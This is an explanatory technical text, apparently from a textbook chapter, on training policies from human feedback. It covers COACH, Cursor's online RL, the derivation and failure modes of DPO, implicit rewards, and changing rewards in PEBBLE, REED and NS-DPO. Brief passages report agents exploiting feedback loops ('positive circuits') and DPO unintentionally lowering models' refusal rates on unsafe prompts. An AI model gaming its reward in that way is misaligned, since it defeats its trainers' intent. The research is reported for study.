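*CueLearner* (2025) describes a method that fits a network to a trainer's feedback on an existing policy, then uses the network repeatedly to refine the agent's actions without asking the trainer again. This approach has limits too, because each refinement moves the actions further from those the trainer judged and makes the network's predictions less reliable. One remedy is to ask the trainer for fresh feedback on the refined actions.

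Another objection is that feedback declines over time. This is a problem for an algorithm that maximises feedback as a reward, since the agent earns less as it gets better. In COACH, silence leaves the policy unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising good behaviour without undoing it. Trainers in the Minecraft study did give less feedback as training went on, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign that it depended on the policy. But most of their early signals were criticism, and a trainer who mainly corrects mistakes will also stop giving feedback when the mistakes stop. The agent can't distinguish this from the silence of a tired trainer, which leaves its remaining mistakes uncorrected.

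Trainers also differ in style. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions, some mostly punished wrong ones, and others gave little feedback. A trainer who approves of nearly everything is a hard case for COACH. In the two-action example, the probability of whichever action the agent takes first rises to 0.73, so the agent is more likely to repeat it and get more praise, and the action can become a habit that the trainer never meant to teach. Direct updates therefore still need feedback whose zero point is meaningful.

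In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examine whether COACH finds the best policy when trainers give perfectly consistent feedback of three kinds: the immediate reward of each action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, or the advantage. They conclude that COACH should converge properly with the advantage but can settle on a worse policy with the other two, because the algorithm ignores the discount factor γ.

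Shah and colleagues give the example of a choice between going left, for a reward of 4 and then 10, and going right, for 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left regardless. Setting λ equal to γ could give the right answer here, because λ also reduces the weight of later feedback. Shah and colleagues reply that this does not fully account for discounting, which also makes decisions late in a run matter less than early ones, whereas COACH gives both the same weight.

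Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ and never lets the trace fade within a run. They prove that its average update equals that of a standard policy-gradient algorithm, so it converges for all three kinds of feedback. When the feedback is the advantage, the proof works because later advantages average to zero, so each action is credited only with its own. In a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs per algorithm and simulated feedback, E-COACH learned well from all three kinds.

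The fix also has drawbacks. For a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds with γ at 0.99, feedback given ten seconds into a run has only 5% of the weight it would have had at the start. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also relies on summing the signals over an endless run. If reaching the goal ends the run, an agent can earn more by repeating a loop that includes some correct moves, the "positive circuit" that Knox and Stone described. COACH without a trace avoids such loops because each signal affects only the action it follows, but it cannot learn from delayed rewards. The choice of trace therefore depends on whether the trainer's feedback already takes the future into account, which an engineer may not know in advance.

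### Live feedback in recent systems

Needing a trainer is less of a problem when an AI product already has many users responding to it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes a language model at the software company Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Cursor considered filtering suggestions with a separate model trained to predict which ones people would accept, but decided to update the suggestion model itself with a policy gradient.

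In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns not to make suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. The zero point is an explicit design choice that sets how likely acceptance should be before the model interrupts someone.

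Cursor's method is on-policy, so the company has to release each new version to users and wait for their responses before updating it again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

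Cursor also updates the policy directly, at a far larger scale than COACH, but it treats the user's response as a reward rather than an advantage, because a programmer accepts a suggestion for being useful, not for improving on the model's usual work. In COACH, silence changes nothing, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds.

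Conversation is harder to use as feedback, because people rarely press a button to rate an answer. Instead, they rephrase the question, correct a mistake or complain. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that updates a personal agent from such responses while people are using it. A separate server extracts two signals from each reply, one about how good the agent's action was and one about what it should have done. The updates are live, but they depend on how the server interprets the user's words, and errors in that interpretation can push the policy towards the wrong behaviour, much as a faulty reward model would.

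*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a simpler method. It shows the model the user's next message and computes how probable each token of the original answer is given that message. Training then moves the policy towards these probabilities. This improved performance on standard tests, but the conversations came from WildChat, a collection of recorded chats. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on user conversations, again using a fixed dataset. It describes a live loop with a continually updated model as a next step.

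## Updating the policy directly from recorded comparisons

The standard direct method for a fixed set of comparisons is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Like the reward-model method, it starts from the KL-penalised objective and the Bradley–Terry model, but it combines them to eliminate the reward term.

### Deriving DPO

With a reward r, a prompt x and an answer y, the earlier formula for the best policy becomes

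π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it requires summing a term for every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Engineers normally start with a reward and look for the best policy. This equation runs the other way, from a policy to the reward for which that policy is best. It still contains Z(x), but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and people compare answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels:

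P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β × (ℓ_chosen − ℓ_rejected))

Here ℓ is an answer's log-ratio, log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is positive if the answer is more probable under the policy than under the reference policy.

The last step is to put the policy in training in place of π\* and adjust its weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is

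−log σ(β × (ℓ_chosen − ℓ_rejected))

This is the reward-model loss, with β times the log-ratio where the reward model's output used to be.

The earlier two-answer example confirms the algebra. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy changes the answers' probabilities from 50% each to 73% and 27%. Their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. Each log-ratio equals its reward minus log Z(x), which is 0.62 here.

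To compute the loss, the engineer runs both answers through the policy and the reference policy and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. Training doesn't require a critic or any newly generated answers from the policy. The recorded answers should ideally come from the reference policy. If they come from a model that is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference policy.

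In its developers' tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. According to Lambert, people took a few months to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Many well-known models then used DPO or a variant, including Zephyr-β in October 2023 and later Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B.

### What an update does

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to

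σ(β × (ℓ_rejected − ℓ_chosen))

which is the probability that the current log-ratios assign to the wrong choice. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every log-ratio is 0 and every comparison has a weight of ½. Pairs that the policy then gets right lose weight, and pairs that it gets wrong gain weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

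The log-ratios have to change a lot before the predictions become confident. If β is 0.1 and the chosen answer's log-ratio is 2 nats (natural-log units, so a factor of e², or about 7) above the rejected one's, the predicted preference is σ(0.2), only 55%. A prediction of 90% takes a difference of about 22 nats, which means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of 3.6 billion. Small changes per token are enough to produce this, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers are 200 tokens long, each token of the chosen answer needs to become only about 6% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less.

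DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training can keep pushing the two answers apart. IPO, whose loss *BPO* (2024) presents alongside DPO's, penalises the squared distance between the difference and a fixed target of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. It drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which a unanimous preference implies an infinite difference in reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs. KTO uses a model of human utility from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

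The log-ratios measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so a policy can predict the preference correctly and still favour the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 10 nats and the chosen answer's true reward is higher by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best policy shifts the balance towards the chosen answer by 0.5/0.1 = 5 nats, so it still favours the rejected answer by 5 nats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO shares the objective of the reward-model route only if the best policy favours every chosen answer.

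That conclusion seems too strong. Training with a reward model has the same best policy, which favours the rejected answer here because the KL penalty outweighs the reward, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The algebra above does not depend on which answer that policy favours. Their practical warning still holds, because a falling DPO loss does not show that the model has come to prefer the better answers. Their method adds a constraint that pushes the model to prefer them.

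### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole answer as a single action, but a robot takes many actions in a row. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a counterpart to DPO for clips of behaviour, based on a different assumption about what people compare.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so under this assumption people are equally likely to prefer either one, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes instead that people prefer the clip whose actions have the higher total advantage. COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but relative to the agent's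 current policy rather than the best possible policy, as in CPL.

This reading removes the need for a reward model. If the objective includes an entropy bonus of strength α, the best policy satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

so an action's advantage is just α times the log of its probability. Substituting this into the preference model gives

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α × (S₁ − S₂))

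where S is the sum of γᵗ log π(a | s) over the steps of a clip. Take two-step clips, with α and γ both equal to 1. If the policy gives the actions in clip 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in clip 2 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, then the products are 0.40 and 0.20. Clip 1 is twice as probable, and the predicted preference for it is 67%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded choices. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both start in the same state.

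CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning on the recordings. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL did best on five of the six tasks when the policy received state readings, and the two methods were about level when it received camera images. CPL's lead grew when every clip was compared with every other. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with the baseline, because CPL trains only one network. However, a program produced all these comparisons from estimated advantages, so by construction the data fitted CPL's assumption that preferences depend on advantages.

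CPL had mixed results with human comparisons. On recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, it scored 109 on one dataset where two reward-model methods scored 87 and 89, but 48 on another where they scored 77 and 72. With so few comparisons, Hejna and colleagues had to train a network to predict which of two clips the person would choose, and used it to label many more pairs. They stress that this network is not a reward model, because it judges whole clips and cannot score a single action, but it is still a separate network that has to learn from human judgements before the policy can.

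### The implicit reward

DPO also fits an implicit reward, which for each answer is β times its log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Conversely, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that a policy is the best one for its own implicit reward under the KL-penalised objective.

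DPO still learns a reward model, without a separate network or a stage in which the policy writes answers and receives scores. An engineer can use the trained policy to score another model's answer by computing the answer's log-ratio. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that split this score into per-token rewards and use them in further reinforcement learning.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

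Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested how well DPO's implicit reward ranks answers outside its training data. They compared it with separate reward models trained on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the same source, the two were about equal, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

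The result is puzzling because both reward models can start from the same language model and minimise the same loss. The separate model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested two explanations.

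One explanation is that a policy has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. To test this, they used a task whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, which was to produce a Hamiltonian cycle. This is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new examples the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, slightly more than the separate model's 98.0%, yet the policy produced no valid routes. Evidently a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so this explanation fails.

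The other explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. Training makes the tokens of the chosen answer more probable, and this can take probability away from other words with the same meaning. A separate reward model's score depends on internal representations, which tend to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on four handwritten answers expressing agreement with a statement and four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate model ranked all the paraphrases correctly. Training had made the implicit reward rank nearly all of them backwards, with only about 2% correct.

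They then trained both kinds on two public datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (mathematics), starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
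| Chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward ranked reworded answers less accurately than the separate model did, as the second explanation predicts. In the chat experiment, though, it was already about eleven points behind on data from the same source, and rewording lowered its accuracy by less (4 points, against 9 for the separate model). The mathematics experiment supports the explanation more clearly, because the implicit reward fell almost to chance on the other mathematics benchmark, which Razin and colleagues count as a change of wording, while the separate model lost nothing. But the implicit reward did ten points better when models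 trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, a result Razin and colleagues leave to future work to explain. It is therefore too broad to say that implicit rewards generalise worse. The mathematical analysis also assumes that training leaves the internal representations unchanged, which the experiments did not impose.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, offers weaker evidence in the same direction. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 55.4 on average, and four separate reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models' training data differed, so the gap may have little to do with the type of reward.

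### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also make the policy less likely to write the answers that people chose. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, and that difference can grow while both answers become less probable. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 5 nats and that of the rejected answer by 27, the difference grows by 22 nats. At β = 0.1, that is enough to predict the human choice with 90% probability, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer.

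Training directly on comparisons can make the preferred answer less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other answers. This is harmless if those are just as good, for example because they say the same thing in different words. But in one experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

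This happens because the two answers are similar. A language model represents each token by a vector, and the update moves the model in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can point towards "Yes".

DPO can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from each of two chat models, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The comparisons did not reward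 helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

Engineers can reduce displacement in several ways:

- **Remove similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers, and kept only the 5% of pairs that were least alike. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the rates fell again.
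- **Collect more distinct answers.** Training on a set of answers from a wider range of models made the chosen answers more probable.
- **Reward the chosen answer itself.** Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answers prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised the rates less than filtering did.
- **Give the rejected item less weight.** CPL multiplies the rejected clip's sum of log-probabilities by a factor between 0 and 1. The policy can then lower its loss by making all the recorded actions more probable, so it has less reason to move towards actions that nobody judged.

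Discarding 85% or more of the comparisons is expensive if people made them. It may often be unnecessary, since DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless for that task. However, *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data, where the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell.

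### Online DPO

With a fixed set of comparisons, nothing evaluates the answers that become more probable during training. If a reinforcement learning policy becomes more likely to produce "Yes", it will eventually do so in training, and the reward model will score it. In offline DPO, "Yes" may never appear in the data. *SAIL* (2026), which applies preference training to image generators, describes the general problem that the comparisons stay the same while the model changes, so the data reflect its current behaviour less and less.

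In online DPO, the current policy generates two or more answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the policy takes DPO steps on the new pairs before generating more answers. Collection has to continue as the policy changes. In the refusal experiment, the models also generated their own answers, but only once, before training began.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that online DPO converges to the correct model in a much simplified setting, where the policy is linear and its answers are numbers rather than text. Better sampled answers also speed up learning in that setting. These results support the idea behind online DPO but give little indication of how many rounds a language model would need.

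Someone or something has to judge the new answers. If people do it, they have to be available throughout training, as in COACH. *SAIL* describes a 2024 method that asks a language model to choose between the two answers. A program can sometimes judge computer code. *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024) uses feedback from a compiler and a language model to train a model that writes code for industrial controllers. A separate reward model can also judge the answers, but this brings back the network that DPO was meant to remove. Alternatively, the policy can judge its own answers through its implicit reward.

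Lin and colleagues compared the last two options using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They measured how often an automatic judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, after adjusting for length. The original model won 5.9% of the time, and ordinary DPO raised this to 10.1%. After two further rounds on new prompts, the win rate reached 13.9% with a separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. Both reward signals were learned from UltraFeedback, whose comparisons GPT-4 had labelled, so the better result required a second trained network but no additional labelled comparisons.

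## When the reward changes while the policy is learning

Christiano and colleagues' system refits its reward model to new comparisons while the policy trains. After the k-th refit, the reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average return under the current reward model, rₖ. The next refit replaces rₖ with rₖ₊₁, which changes the objective. If the two models score some of the policy's behaviour differently, the reward is non-stationary. The critic's estimates are then out of date because they predict the return under rₖ. The rewards in a replay buffer are also out of date, because they come from whichever model was current when the agent acted.

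Adjusting the normalisation during training changes the reward, as refitting does. People can also change their minds, which is known as preference drift. This makes the comparisons themselves out of date, so it affects direct methods too.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start would avoid refits, but it worked poorly in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, because refits also correct mistakes.

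### How old labels mislead the critic

Suppose that an agent makes a single choice between actions A and B. The old reward model scores A as 1 and B as 0, and the new one reverses the scores. The replay buffer holds 50,000 examples of each action, and the old model labelled 80% of them. The critic learns the average label for each action:

- A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

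The current reward model scores B higher, but the critic still gives A the higher value, and the policy is trained on the critic's values. New experience corrects this slowly, because an agent that always takes A adds only one more A with a label of 0 at each step. If the buffer never discards anything, the agent has to take A another 150,000 times before the average label for A falls to 0.2.

Old labels can mislead the critic even when the old and new reward models rank the actions the same way. A refit can raise every reward by the same amount without changing any predicted preference. Suppose the old model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, and the new one gives them 0.9 and 1.1. If 80% of A's labels are new but only 20% of B's are, the averages are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. The critic then ranks A above B only because the agent has taken A more often since the refit.

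In longer tasks the critic also learns from its own estimates, so correct reward labels don't make it accurate straight away. Its training target for each step is the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. If every reward rises from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the value of an endless run rises from 0 to 100. But the first round of updates raises the estimate only to 1, the second to 1.99, and the hundredth to about 63.

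### Learning only from recent behaviour

Christiano and colleagues handled the changing reward by using on-policy algorithms. They used A2C, an actor–critic method, for the Atari games and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that also limits the size of each policy update, for the simulated robots. These algorithms don't accumulate old reward labels, but the critic still has to adjust each time the reward model is refitted.

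The policy has to adjust too, which is difficult if it has almost stopped exploring. If it gives A a probability of 0.99, the agent tries B about once in 100 steps and has few chances to find that B now earns more. Christiano and colleagues thought that TRPO might explore too little when the reward was changing, so they added an entropy bonus. Its coefficient was 0.01 on most robot tasks and 0.001 on a swimming task. They adjusted no other setting of the reinforcement-learning algorithms.

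They also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. None of these removed the entropy bonus or tried an off-policy algorithm. The experiments show that the whole system can learn from a changing reward, but not how much the entropy bonus or the on-policy algorithm helped.

An on-policy agent needs far more practice than an off-policy one. An entropy bonus also has a drawback, because it encourages the policy to keep taking actions it would otherwise drop.

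### Relabelling the replay buffer

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the old experience but updates its rewards. The system uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and after each refit it recomputes every reward in the replay buffer with the new reward model. In the example above, all the A labels become 0 and all the B labels become 1. The critic can then learn the new order from experience the agent already has.

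The system can rescore a recorded action without repeating it or asking anyone to judge it again, because the reward depends only on the recorded state and action. This requires one pass of the reward model over the buffer after every refit. The pass took little computation for Lee and colleagues, whose reward model was an ensemble of three networks with three layers of 256 units each.

Refits were also rare. On the walking and running tasks, the system requested comparisons every 20,000 steps. The budget of 1,400 comparisons ran out after 10 sessions (about 200,000 steps) on two of the tasks and after 20 sessions (about 400,000 steps) on the third. After that, there were no new comparisons to change the reward.

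Relabelling would take more compute with a reward model the size of a language model. But relabelling is unnecessary in the basic language-model recipe, because the reward model stays fixed and PPO is on-policy. Stale labels are mainly a problem for agents that learn off-policy while people are still giving feedback.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an on-policy baseline, Preference PPO, on three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a walking quadruped. Preference PPO was their own version of Christiano and colleagues' system, with PPO as its learning algorithm. A program made the preference comparisons from the true reward, and each result is an average of ten runs.

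With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched SAC and beat Preference PPO on six robot-arm tasks.

Besides relabelling, PEBBLE differed from Preference PPO in having an exploration phase before the first comparisons, a different rule for choosing clips and a different learning algorithm. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its results on the walker and the quadruped, so relabelling can't explain the whole gap between the two systems.

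A better test of relabelling is Lee and colleagues' ablation on the quadruped task, in which they added their techniques one at a time, with 1,400 comparisons in each case. Relabelling improved performance significantly before they added the exploration phase. Because the learning algorithm and the number of comparisons stayed the same, this is good evidence that stale labels do harm. But it covers only one task, and the comparisons came from a program that applied a fixed standard without error.

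### Relabelling in 2026

Engineers still use the technique. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, chose the better traffic scene in each pair from their descriptions. The system collected new comparisons every 5,000 steps and relabelled the whole buffer each time it refitted the reward model.

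In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues told the language model to reduce carbon emissions while keeping traffic moving. For the first 20,000 steps, the agent learned more slowly than agents with fixed reward formulas. After about 40,000 steps, it did better than agents trained only to maximise traffic or only to minimise emissions. It let through about as many vehicles as an agent trained on a weighted sum of the two goals, but carbon emissions were slightly higher, at about 65 grams a second against 60. The researchers had chosen the weights for that sum by trying nine settings.

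They suggest that the changing reward caused the slow start. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The early reward model had also learned from few comparisons, so its scores may have been wrong, and relabelling applies the current model's mistakes to the whole buffer. A run without relabelling, or one with a reward model fitted in advance, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

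Each run in this study used about 20,000 language model judgements, which cost $0.10 to $0.20 in total. The system discarded 44% of them because the model was unsure. Frequent refits are affordable at that price and no longer depend on human time, but the critic still has to adjust to each new reward.

### Making the reward change more gradually

Engineers can also make the changes to the reward smaller or less frequent. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) uses several such methods. Its system learns the reward from an overall performance score that a program supplies, rather than from human judgements, but the policy still has to learn while the reward changes.

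Qian, Weng and Tan kept a second copy of the reward network, called a target network, and updated it only at intervals. The idea comes from deep Q-networks, a reinforcement-learning method that stabilises training with a slowly updated copy of the critic. They trained their policy on a weighted sum of the scores from the current reward network and the target network.

If the two networks have equal weight in the earlier example, a refit moves the rewards for A and B from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each. They reach 0 and 1 only when the system next updates the copy. This gives the policy more time to adjust, but until then it trains on an outdated reward even though a newer one is available.

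In a driving simulator, Qian and colleagues scored agents on safety, speed, distance covered and how well they stayed in the centre of the lane. Removing the target network lowered the score and made results more variable. This suggests that changing the reward gradually can help, at least when a program supplies the score. With human judges, the benefit would depend on how wrong the old reward was.

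Their system also trains the reward model and the policy in separate phases, so the reward stays fixed while the policy trains. PEBBLE also keeps the reward fixed between feedback sessions. Longer phases give the critic more time to adapt to the new reward, but they also give the policy more time to exploit a mistake in it.

The networks' relative learning speeds also matter. Qian and colleagues required the reward model to learn at least as fast as the critic, and the critic at least as fast as the policy. A slow policy gives the other two networks time to adapt to its current behaviour, so it is trained on rewards and estimates that have nearly settled, even when the reward model learns fastest. However, the policy then needs more updates. They did not test this rule separately in their main ablation.

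Christiano and colleagues instead collected new comparisons more slowly as training went on. The number per step fell roughly in inverse proportion to the steps completed, so about as many arrived between steps 1 million and 2 million as between 2 million and 4 million. Each new comparison also made up a smaller share of the total, so later refits were likely to change the reward less. The schedule provides plenty of feedback early on but is slow to correct a mistake that appears late in training.

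### Does a steadier reward produce a better policy?

A reward model is likely to change most when it has been trained on few comparisons. Many different reward functions can fit 50 comparisons, so training on a few more may produce a quite different function. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this instability by giving the reward model more to learn from.

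Their method, REED, also trains part of the reward network to encode the current state and action so that a small extra network can predict a representation of the next state from the encoding. This training needs no human judgements, so it can use every step in the replay buffer. The human comparisons are then needed only to learn how to turn the encoding into a reward.

Metcalf and colleagues measured stability by computing how much the predicted reward for each step in the buffer varied across refits. They tested PEBBLE with and without REED on the walker and quadruped tasks, with ten runs each. REED made the rewards steadier when there were few comparisons, but with 500 or more, the rewards varied by similar amounts in both versions.

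The table shows how well the policies did when a program supplied error-free comparisons. Each score is the policy's true reward divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

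The walker results fit the idea that a steadier reward produces a better policy. REED helped a great deal with 50 comparisons, when it also made the reward steadier, and much less with 500, when it did not. The quadruped results don't fit, because REED's lead grew from 0.27 with 50 comparisons to 0.54 with 500 even though its advantage in stability had largely disappeared. Something else must explain most of that gain, perhaps a more accurate reward.

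Metcalf and colleagues conclude that stability explains only part of the improvement. Stability is also an imperfect measure of a reward model's quality. A reward model that never changed would have no variation, however wrong it was, while one correcting a serious mistake would have a lot.

REED takes extra computing time, and the version in the table failed on robot-arm tasks when the agent worked from state readings. The states were so similar that the network learned to give them all nearly the same encoding. A version with a different training loss avoided this problem.

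### Separating a changing reward from a wrong one

A policy can do badly because its reward keeps changing or because the reward is inaccurate. These problems usually occur together, since an early reward model is less accurate and more likely to change.

Metcalf and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to separating them. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the final reward model, and used it to train a new policy from scratch, so only the first policy was trained on a changing reward. If the changes themselves did much harm, the second policy should have done better.

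On the walker task, the new policy usually did slightly worse than the original. On the quadruped task with REED, the new policy did about the same with 200 comparisons and better with more. Without REED, the new quadruped policy did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of comparisons.

These results suggest that a changing reward doesn't always do serious harm, but they don't isolate its effect. The first policy trained on less accurate rewards early on, which is a disadvantage separate from the reward changing. The second policy was also at a disadvantage, because the reward model had learned from the first policy's behaviour and might score new behaviour inaccurately. Metcalf and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting on the walker task.

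A cleaner test would start from a known reward and add errors of a fixed size. In half the runs the errors would stay the same, and in the other half the program would draw new ones at each refit. It would relabel the buffer in both cases. The reward would be equally inaccurate in all the runs, so any difference in performance would come from the changes in the errors.

It is not obvious whether policies would do better with reward errors that keep changing or with fixed ones. Changing errors would force the critic to keep adjusting, but they might partly cancel out over time, whereas a policy could learn to exploit a fixed error. None of these studies tested this. The PEBBLE ablation shows only that old labels do harm, and relabelling removes that harm while the reward continues to change.

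### When people change their minds

Offline DPO has no reward model to refit, and its loss function stays the same throughout training. This is an advantage over a system that keeps updating its reward, but it doesn't protect against preference drift. People's opinions can change while engineers are collecting data, and a new group of judges may have different standards.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to this problem. Suppose engineers collect the same number of comparisons in each of 100 periods, and people choose answer A over B in the first 80 periods and B over A in the last 20. Ordinary DPO treats all the comparisons alike, so its best fit is an 80% preference for A. The arithmetic is the same as in the replay-buffer example, but relabelling with a new reward model would not help, because a model fitted to the old comparisons would reproduce the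 old preference.

Son and colleagues instead give older comparisons less weight. Their method, NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), multiplies each comparison's loss by a fixed factor below 1 for every period of its age. With a factor of 0.95, the latest comparisons have a weight of 1 and those from 50 periods earlier have 0.08. In the example, the last 20 periods carry about 65% of the total weight, and the best-fitting preference becomes 65% for B.

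One experiment tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, using survey questions about global issues. The preferred answers gradually changed from those common in the United States to those common in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences with an accuracy of over 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignored the date. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference to the accuracy of ordinary DPO.

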